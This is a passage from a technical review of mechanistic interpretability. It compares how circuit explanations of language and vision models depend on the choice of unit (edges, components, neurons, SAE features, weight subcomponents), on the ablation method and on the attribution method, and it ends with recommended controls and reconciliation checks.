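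Makou and colleagues also found a reason why incomplete circuits can look good. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components and a circuit includes only three of those edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps those three and ablates the other 37, while source-level evaluation keeps all 40 because the head is in the circuit. Many studies effectively use source-level evaluation. When applied to only the edges common to all five conditions, rather than to the complete circuits, it raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%.

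The stricter test can give the higher score. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit scored higher under edge ablation than under node ablation, presumably because the edges that only edge ablation removes work against the right answer. Whichever test gives the higher score, a circuit specified as a list of edges should be tested edge by edge, because node ablation keeps connections that the explanation leaves out.

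### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Mahale argues that phantom specialization does not explain the 73.2%, because the circuits in the grid are not functionally interchangeable. The designs differ in several ways that could account for this.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Mainly the method | Word frequency |
| Model and task | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Five Pythia models, mainly copying |
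| Edge selection | Gradient-based scores | ACDC |
| Circuit accuracy | About 51% at the smallest sizes, 95% at the largest | At least 80% of the model's own accuracy, except in the smallest model |
| Test of function | Are two circuits right on the same prompts? | The same, plus transfer of edges and swapped activations |

The difference in accuracy is probably the most important, because two circuits that choose at random have no shared function to find. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits chose between the two names little better than chance.

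Mahale's main evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two circuits would reach by chance given their accuracies, with 1 being perfect agreement. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples overall, but kappa was only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the largest sizes, where the circuits agreed on 92% of examples. Most of that 92% comes from both circuits being right nearly all the time, and the low kappa means their few mistakes fall on different prompts.

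Makou and colleagues report higher agreement, 78% to 93% in all but the smallest model, but two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree about as often. Their circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of examples at the lower accuracy and on 92% at the higher. The two studies may therefore not disagree on this measure. The evidence for a shared mechanism in the Pythia models comes from the transfer of edges and from swapped activations, and Mahale ran neither test.

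A third study, on the same model and task as Mahale's, shows that accurate circuits can be nearly disjoint. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a second circuit while penalizing overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, each still ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Mahale's circuits could therefore overlap little and still be good. Exhaustive searches of toy networks had already shown that explanations need not be unique.

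Some of the variety among circuits comes from tests that are too easy, such as choosing the correct one of two names. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit through head 10.7 that passed this test 87% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as one that works against the correct name in the intact model, so the circuit is unlikely to be how the model normally finds the answer. When circuits from another extraction method had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between them was 34%, compared with 6% when they only had to get the task right.

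Noise in the data also contributes to disagreement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts and extracted a new circuit each time. The circuits overlapped by 56% on average. For the task of completing a year with a later one, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the same Llama model. Their error rates were almost equal, at 20% and 19%, but they shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. This instability does not prove that a model has several equally good circuits, because better estimates or more data might remove some of it.

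The conclusions of Mahale and of Makou and colleagues therefore conflict less than they appear to. The edges included in a circuit can change with the settings, and such a change is poor evidence that the mechanism has changed. We don't yet know whether Mahale's more accurate circuits share a mechanism. One could take the circuits that retain at least 80% of GPT-2's accuracy and test whether adding the edges unique to one also improves the others.

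### Twelve neurons that matter only under zero ablation

The same problem arises with neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected the neurons in two layers that had the largest effects under zero ablation. Setting twelve of them to zero cut the model's margin (the right letter's logit minus the wrong letter's) by 27%. Setting twelve random neurons to zero had no measurable effect.

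The group passed other checks that researchers often treat as convincing. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. The group also worked on rephrased questions, and it cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. One neuron in layer 14 was the strongest for every question.

Yavuz then replaced the twelve activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% or less. Replacing them with their averages also had almost no effect. This is because these neurons barely vary. An activation was typically 2.53 in size and differed from its average over the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing a neuron therefore changes its activation about twenty times as much as replacing it with its average.

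An analyst who used zero ablation would call these neurons necessary for the answer, and one who used resampling would call them irrelevant. Both would be correct. The model needs the neurons' steady output to do the task well, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything specific to Paris. If the first analyst had studied neurons and the second had studied heads, they might well have attributed their disagreement to that difference rather than to the ablation method.

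The study is small, and selecting neurons by zero ablation favors neurons that the task needs but that don't carry the answer. Still, it shows that a comparison with random neurons, the usual control, cannot distinguish these neurons from ones that do carry the answer.

### Controls to run before comparing granularities

1. Use the same model, prompts and measure of success for both accounts, and the same attribution method where possible, since methods such as EAP-IG (based on integrated gradients) and RelP can pick different units.
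2. Test both accounts with zero ablation and with values from closely matched prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this reason. If the verdict changes, work out which question each ablation asks.
3. Evaluate a list of edges at the edge level, and report the token positions and the order of averaging.
4. Repeat each analysis on resampled prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and a mean overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Where that costs too much, Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, keeping the edges that appear in most of them.
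5. Set a minimum accuracy for every circuit, and compare it with random circuits of the same size.
6. Run each circuit on the other's inputs, and check that the test can detect a difference in a model known to have one.
7. Report what share of the defensible settings supports the claim, including the settings that produced no circuit.
8. Compare the gap between granularities with the gap between repeated analyses at a single granularity. Blame the units only if the first gap is clearly larger.

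## Component, neuron and feature circuits compared on the same tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani compared circuits of components, neurons and SAE features while keeping everything else fixed, which shows what the choice of unit contributes to a disagreement. They tested whether the same units matter on different examples of a task (consistency) and whether those units matter more for that task than for others (specificity). Component circuits were consistent but not specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits.

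### How they measured it

They used five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. There were six tasks:

- Addition, such as "47 + 63"
- Boolean Logic, such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification (IOI)
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the color of an object in a short passage
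- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%, once with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, and once with RelP. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

A task's circuit S contains the units that reach the top 10% on at least half of the examples. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, then

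reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Only a, b and c appear in at least half of them, so S = {a, b, c}. S covers 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the three circuits, and reuse is 67%. If each circuit's units were chosen at random, almost no units would reach the threshold and reuse would be about zero.

For specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's activations to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples:

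specificity gap for task A = drop on A from removing A's circuit − average drop on A from removing the other tasks' circuits

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers a model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the circuits for two other tasks lowers it by 55 and 61 points, an average of 58. The gap between 60 and that average is 2 points, so the "addition circuit" is barely specific to addition. If removing the other two circuits had lowered accuracy on addition by 20 and 30 points, an average of 25, the gap would be 35 points.

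### Results for components and neurons

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

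Necessity here is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the circuit than from removing an equal number of random units of the same type, as a share of the model's original accuracy.

Neuron reuse is low whatever the cutoff. It was far below component reuse at every circuit size, and a stricter threshold lowers it further. If a unit has to appear in at least 85% of examples, neuron reuse is practically zero, while component reuse under EAP-IG still averages 60.8%. The twelve neurons that Yavuz found have a steady output that the model needs. Replacing such neurons with their averages should do little harm, but the neuron circuits were about as necessary under mean ablation (0.49 and 0.45) as under zero ablation, so the neurons that recur are not all of this kind.

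High reuse alone is weak evidence of how a model performs a task. Li and Subramani also followed the components of OLMo-2-1B through its training on about 4 trillion tokens, and reuse was highest in the first 32 billion, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks. An earlier paper, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), linked generalization to a different kind of consistency, between the subtasks of one task.

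### Features behave much like neurons

To test whether learned features are both consistent and specific, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with EAP-IG on Gemma 2 2B, which has public SAEs for the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from Addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The average specificity gap, as a share of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. SAEs with four times as many features gave about the same reuse on the three tasks tested.

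The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits (226 units against 2,242 on average). This is partly because the researchers scored only features whose activation differed between the original and corrupted prompts and kept the top 10% of those, so each example's feature circuit was small from the start. The SAEs also left 6% to 53% of the activation variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The researchers kept this remainder fixed when they removed features, so any information in it survived the ablation. The result is for one model and doesn't show whether features are the better unit for other reasons.

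### Three tasks that do not fit the pattern

Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left the models' accuracy on the task unchanged, and the feature analysis suggests why. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features shared across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A set of units can therefore recur because the prompts look alike, without determining the answer. The threshold for how often a unit must recur may also exclude units that matter. Franco and colleagues found that IOI circuits in GPT-2 small fall into groups by name order, and a unit that served only one of two equally common orders would appear in at most about half of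 the examples.

The researchers split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to one task, using only components that appeared in every example. For most tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was an exception. Ablating its exclusive components cut accuracy by 95% on addition but only 25% on other tasks. A component circuit can therefore contain task-specific parts that don't show up in the average gap.

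The Boolean Logic task had high component reuse but low necessity at both levels of detail. The models answered only 57% to 88% of its questions correctly, and guessing would get about half of them right, so ablation had little room to lower accuracy. The lack of a specificity gap here is therefore weak evidence about the task's circuit.

### Two methods, two different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often select different units for a circuit. Their component circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while the EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Which components were in a circuit therefore depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by 16%.

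The main finding holds despite this, because it concerns the circuits' properties rather than which parts they contain. Switching from components to neurons changed median reuse by 74 to 85 points, while switching methods changed it by at most 10 points. The specificity gap shows the same pattern. But a claim such as "these 24 blocks are the addition circuit" does not hold, since the other method would select a different set.

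Component circuits also vary more in specificity than the averages show. Under RelP, the gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. RelP's component circuits had a necessity of only 0.11, so the gap in those three models may be small because removing the circuit does little damage to any task.

It is not clear which method to trust. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution scores with the effects measured by activation patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution from a single gradient. They did not include EAP-IG in that test. In a separate test on feature circuits, RelP and integrated gradients were about equally faithful. Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG's edge circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy in their larger Pythia models,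 while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Li and Subramani judged their circuits by removing them, which would not expose this kind of failure.

Changing the discovery method can also shift a circuit from attention heads to MLP blocks. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small in their CircuitKIT paper, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The gradient-based methods recovered 60% to 67% of the 15 heads they took as the known circuit. A gradient-free method recovered none of those heads, and twelve of its top fifteen components were MLP blocks, yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness. Together with Chen and colleagues' nearly disjoint circuits for the same task, this result makes it less surprising that two methods can disagree about which units belong to a circuit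 and both find units that matter.

### Why component circuits overlap

One explanation is that some components do work that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani examined the other three, all attention heads. One sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common way for a head to stay idle. Another sent most of its attention to the body of the prompt, with a large share on whatever the task was about: digits in Addition, truth values in Boolean Logic and names in IOI. The third divided its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, and attended more to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These patterns support the explanation for the heads, but nobody has yet examined what the 14 MLP blocks do.

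The overlap could also reflect real reuse, where the model applies one operation to different problems. Earlier studies took shared heads as evidence of a shared algorithm. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found that IOI and a task about colored objects shared 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium. But a shared head may do different things in the two tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts, each saying whether an arrow connected two of the points A, B and C. One task asked whether A led to C by way of B, and another asked whether an arrow went directly from A to C. Although the facts were the same, nudging the same head affected later heads differently in the two tasks. In one Falcon model, the effect of the first head on the third was more than twice as large in one task as in the other.

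Without changing the prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett then added a vector to the early activations of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, which switched the models from reading one fact to reading another. The same heads began to respond to the new fact. One could describe such a head as having one general function, reading whichever fact the task requires, or a different function in each task. Either way, a list of shared components would not show the change. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that a head used in several tasks often produces a distinct output for each.

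Superposition is another possible explanation. If a component represents many features at once, two tasks can share it while using different features inside it. Different tasks share almost no neurons, which fits the general idea that components are too coarse to separate tasks. But this doesn't require superposition, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks may use different ones. If superposition within neurons also explained their low consistency, learned features should recur much more often than neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, they did so only on Addition, although flaws in the SAEs could be hiding a wider improvement.

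Circuit size probably explains part of the result too. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% of components can include nearly all the blocks. Its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads, and in one of the two Gemma models the EAP-IG circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI are identical. Removing 24 blocks disables about 221,000 neurons, roughly a hundred times as many as the average neuron circuit contains. If that much damage reduces accuracy on every task to chance, no matter which task's circuit is removed, the specificity gap will be near zero regardless of how the model works.

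The random control has the same problem, because it should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but only two blocks are outside the circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit includes all 28. The necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG components may therefore partly measure how much more a whole MLP block matters than an attention head.

Varying the circuit size provides a partial check. Most gaps were still close to zero when circuits contained the top 5% of components, but with the top 1%, Addition's component circuit became specific in most models. For neurons under EAP-IG, enlarging the circuits from the top 10% to the top 30% reduced the gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Size therefore affects the results, but the study does not compare components and neurons with the same share of the network removed.

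Measured overlap also depends on which parts of the circuits are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from two versions of a small transformer trained to choose the next step of a proof. The circuits' top ten heads overlapped far more than their groups of connections did. Much of the overlap between heads came from a fixed rule for breaking ties, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

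### What each circuit lets a reader infer

A component circuit and a neuron circuit for addition can both be right. The component circuit predicts that removing certain MLP blocks will break addition, and the neuron circuit predicts that removing certain neurons inside those blocks will harm addition more than it harms other tasks. They conflict only if someone takes the component circuit to mean that its blocks are used only for addition.

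A reader can infer from a component circuit which large parts of the model matter on most prompts of a task, provided that removing them does more damage than a well-matched control. The circuit doesn't show that the model could still do other tasks without those parts, so editing a whole weight matrix inside one of them may affect those tasks too. Showing that the circuit is specific to one task requires a separate test, such as the one that identified the components exclusive to Addition.

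A neuron circuit supports only a relative claim about specificity, that a task depends more on its own neurons than on another task's. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on Addition, CopyColors and the ARC tasks by 55% to 100%, and removing another task's neurons still reduced it by 26% to 31%. The circuit also doesn't describe how the model handles a particular prompt, since typically about 96% of the neurons that score highly on an example lie outside it. Tracing the neurons for that prompt is a better way to explain a single output. Li and Subramani tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters on short-answer tasks, and they note that larger models might have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

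## Neurons or learned features as the unit

Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits and feature circuits were about equally consistent and specific, so those two measures give little reason to prefer either unit. The remaining dispute is whether to explain a model with its own neurons, which may each represent several things, or with features from a separate network that only approximates the model.

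### What stands in for the activations

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f holds the latents, σ sets most of them to zero, and dᵢ, the i-th column of W_dec, is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping the number of active latents small. These goals conflict, so the reconstruction is never exact:

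x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b_dec + ε

The last term, ε, is the error term, which contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its latents stand in for the block's computation as well as its result. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can write to several layers. A replacement model uses such latents in place of the original activations throughout the network, and researchers then trace circuits through the replacement model. Arora and colleagues instead use "replacement model" to mean the version of the original model from which RelP computes its gradients.

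Researchers who build a replacement model have to decide what to do with ε. If they drop it, the replacement performs worse than the original model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on GPT-4 in which an SAE with 16 million latents replaced the activations of a single layer. The resulting model performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

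If researchers keep the error term ε, the output is correct, but the circuit may contain a node that nobody can interpret. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), one circuit is for a feature that responds to the left side of objects, and its inputs include features for particular positions in the image and the error term from layer 2. Suppose a feature circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 with its error nodes and 0.55 without them. The labeled features then account for 0.55, and the other 0.35 depends on error nodes that the explanation doesn't cover.

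### Features from dictionaries of different sizes

If learned features were the model's true parts, every good dictionary should contain the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. The tests used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

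Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched version counts it twice, so overlapping latents have to be swapped rather than added. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

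In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, first adding the latents with no close match and then swapping the overlapping groups. Each step improved the reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

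However, some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once and seemed to combine them, so a larger dictionary is not simply a more complete one. The sparsity penalty may explain this. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents uses two of them to describe a blue square, one for the color and one for the shape. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination and use only one at a time. The penalty favors the second dictionary even if the model itself handles color and shape separately.

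To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions dᵢ of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

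This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in their directions. A latent for Einstein may therefore contain something that its listed parts don't. A model may also store facts about Einstein that don't follow from his being a famous German scientist, and a single unit for him would help explain those. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

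### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Feature splitting occurs when a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Anthropic researchers found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A circuit can therefore gain nodes just because someone trained a larger dictionary.

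In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A latent for words that begin with S might not fire on "short", because a latent for "short" already encodes its first letter. Someone who ablated the general latent could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the first letter of "short". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption among the known defects of SAEs, along with sensitivity to random initialization. It cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. Two teams could thus study the same layer with dictionaries of the same size and still identify different features.

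### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

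They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with SAEs in which some parts were random. The partly random SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones on how well a language model could describe their latents (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact about a city without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

The closest match usually came from a version whose directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a direction of length 1 can still have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction. When the directions stayed fixed, the score for changing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. So learning helps, but a high score on these tests doesn't establish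 that an SAE has found parts of the model. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

Average scores can also hide problems with the features that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features that contributed the most activation were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. An explanation could therefore depend on a dictionary's worst features even when the dictionary scores well on average.

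### The case for neurons

Earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features usually counted the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations before the down-projection, which made their circuits about 100 times smaller. They found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 sentence pairs for each of four kinds of sentence from a subject–verb agreement benchmark, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs.

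Circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons when researchers used integrated gradients for scoring. Scoring with RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neuron circuits therefore had a poor reputation partly because of where researchers measured the neurons and partly because of how they scored them. Hidden activations also gave the smallest circuits when scoring used only the original sentences, without their singular or plural counterparts.

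The feature circuits could include error terms as nodes, so the comparison did not put SAEs at a disadvantage by discarding what they missed. Neurons have no error term, and researchers can study them at any point in a model's training without fitting a new dictionary each time.

Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, though, and the circuits contain no attention heads. In "The athlete that the managers like", attention heads must carry information about the subject forward to the verb, and a list of MLP neurons doesn't explain how they do this. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many nodes for a person to interpret easily. They see a need for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically.

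### Vision transformers and the MIB benchmark

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that feature circuits did much better than neuron circuits in three image models, tested on 1,500 images. The table gives faithfulness as a percentage, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The corrected rows use a method that reduces noise in the gradients.

| | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
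|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, uncorrected gradients | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Features, uncorrected gradients | 74 | 64 | 52 |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61 | 43 | 32 |
| Features, corrected gradients | 94 | 85 | 82 |

This result may not contradict Arora and colleagues. The SAEs in the study read from the residual stream, so the "neurons" were probably coordinates of the residual stream, which have no natural axes. If so, the result agrees with their finding that such coordinates need large circuits. Repeating the comparison with the hidden activations of the image models' MLP blocks would settle whether the two studies conflict. As in the language model, the scoring method mattered a great deal, and correcting the gradients more than doubled the neuron score for the supervised model. People who did not know which was which also rated the features more interpretable than the neurons in every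 layer.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a different kind of test, which checks whether a method can find the units that carry a particular piece of information, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The test copies those units' values from a prompt where the right answer is, say, third into the model's run on another prompt. If the units carry the position, the model should now choose the third answer. The table gives the percentage of these answer-position swaps that worked on easy science questions, averaged over layers.

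| Units swapped | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 43 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 55 |
| Selected coordinates | 63 | 69 |
| Directions learned for this variable | 76 | 74 |

The last row uses distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from examples of the target variable, so its lead is unsurprising. More surprisingly, SAE features did no better than plain coordinates. These coordinates, called neurons in the benchmark, come from the residual stream, so the result does not directly support Arora and colleagues' choice of unit.

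This result also differs from the one for image models, where features did far better than coordinates, but the two tests measure different things. A circuit has to work with few units, while the benchmark's score doesn't depend on how many coordinates a method swaps. Features could therefore be better for short explanations without being better at isolating a known variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later benchmark entries using nonlinear functions did substantially better. For some variables, the best unit may not be a neuron, an SAE feature or a direction.

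### Mechanisms in the weights

Neurons and features are both units of activation. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) proposes dividing up the weights instead, an approach called parameter decomposition. If a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, some part of its weights should hold that fact, and removing that part should not change the model's output on inputs that don't require the fact. Sharkey calls such parts mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism.

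In practice, the method writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which reads from the direction v_c and writes to the direction u_c. Δ is the remainder. Infinitely many such sums exist, so training optimizes for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. Removing any combination of the subcomponents an input doesn't need, wholly or in part, must also leave the model's output on that input unchanged.

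The first method of this kind took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust method that takes less compute and tests random removals of subcomponents. The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues also searches for the removals that do the most damage. When they applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, an average of 205 of the 38,912 subcomponents mattered at any one token position.

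Requiring the output to survive every combination of removals is meant to prevent feature splitting. If the method replaced one general subcomponent with ten narrow ones and marked only one as necessary on each input, the other nine would have to be harmless whether on or off. But with several of them on, the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction, so training would select against the split. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

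The method also found units that span several attention heads. One head in the model's second layer looks like a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and a single pair of subcomponents produces this behavior in all of them. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated the attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong. An explanation that credits the behavior to one head would therefore be incomplete.

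The decomposition still loses much of the model's ability. With every subcomponent switched on and Δ left out, the model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute. With only the necessary subcomponents on, it performed as well as the original had after between 8% and 12%. The output also broke down completely when the search for damaging removals ran for 160 steps instead of 20. Subcomponents gave a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than transcoders under each method's usual training, but not when both were trained on the same objective.

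### How each side answers the others

Zhang and Wang raise the main objection to using neurons as the unit. If a neuron mixes several concepts, knowing that it affected the output doesn't tell us which concept did. A sparse neuron circuit doesn't solve this, because each of its few neurons can still mix several concepts. The best reply is recent evidence that neurons mix concepts less than researchers had thought. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora and colleagues add that SAEs make assumptions about features that may be wrong, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from neurons first.

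Supporters of features can accept that no dictionary is canonical and still find dictionaries of different sizes useful. Researchers can choose the number of units in an SAE, while the architecture fixes the number of neurons. This is a good defense of using features to describe a model, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a particular feature is a part the model uses, because that claim shouldn't depend on the size of the dictionary.

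Sharkey argues that parameter decomposition can't miss a mechanism, because the parts must add up to the original weights. But Δ makes the sum exact even when the other parts are poor, so Δ needs the same scrutiny as an SAE's error term. In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai asked why decomposing parameters is so different from decomposing activations, and showed that much of the argument still makes sense with one word swapped for the other. Sharkey replied that the approach keeps most existing ideas and aims to fix specific problems with them. The splitting test is the best evidence so far that it fixes one of these problems, but that evidence comes only from small models.

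### When a neuron account and a feature account differ

Suppose one team attributes a model's choice of a plural verb to 50 neurons in an MLP block, and another attributes it to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature labeled "plural subject". If the SAE reads the block's output, we can calculate how much the neurons contribute to the feature. The block's output is Σ aⱼwⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼ is the vector it writes. If the feature is latent i, its input, apart from constant terms, is the dot product of this output with an encoder vector eᵢ, so neuron j contributes aⱼ(eᵢ · wⱼ). If the latent's input is 6.0 and the 50 neurons contribute 5.1 of it, the teams have probably found the same thing. If they contribute only 0.4, the neurons affect the verb by some other route, or one of the accounts is wrong.

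The next step is to check the error term, ε. Ablating the 50 neurons changes the block's output, and this change is the sum of a change in x̂ and a change in ε. Applying each part separately shows which one affects the verb. If most of the effect comes through ε, the neurons carry information that the dictionary misses, and the feature account is incomplete. If most of it comes through x̂, the dictionary contains the information, perhaps in latents that the second team overlooked.

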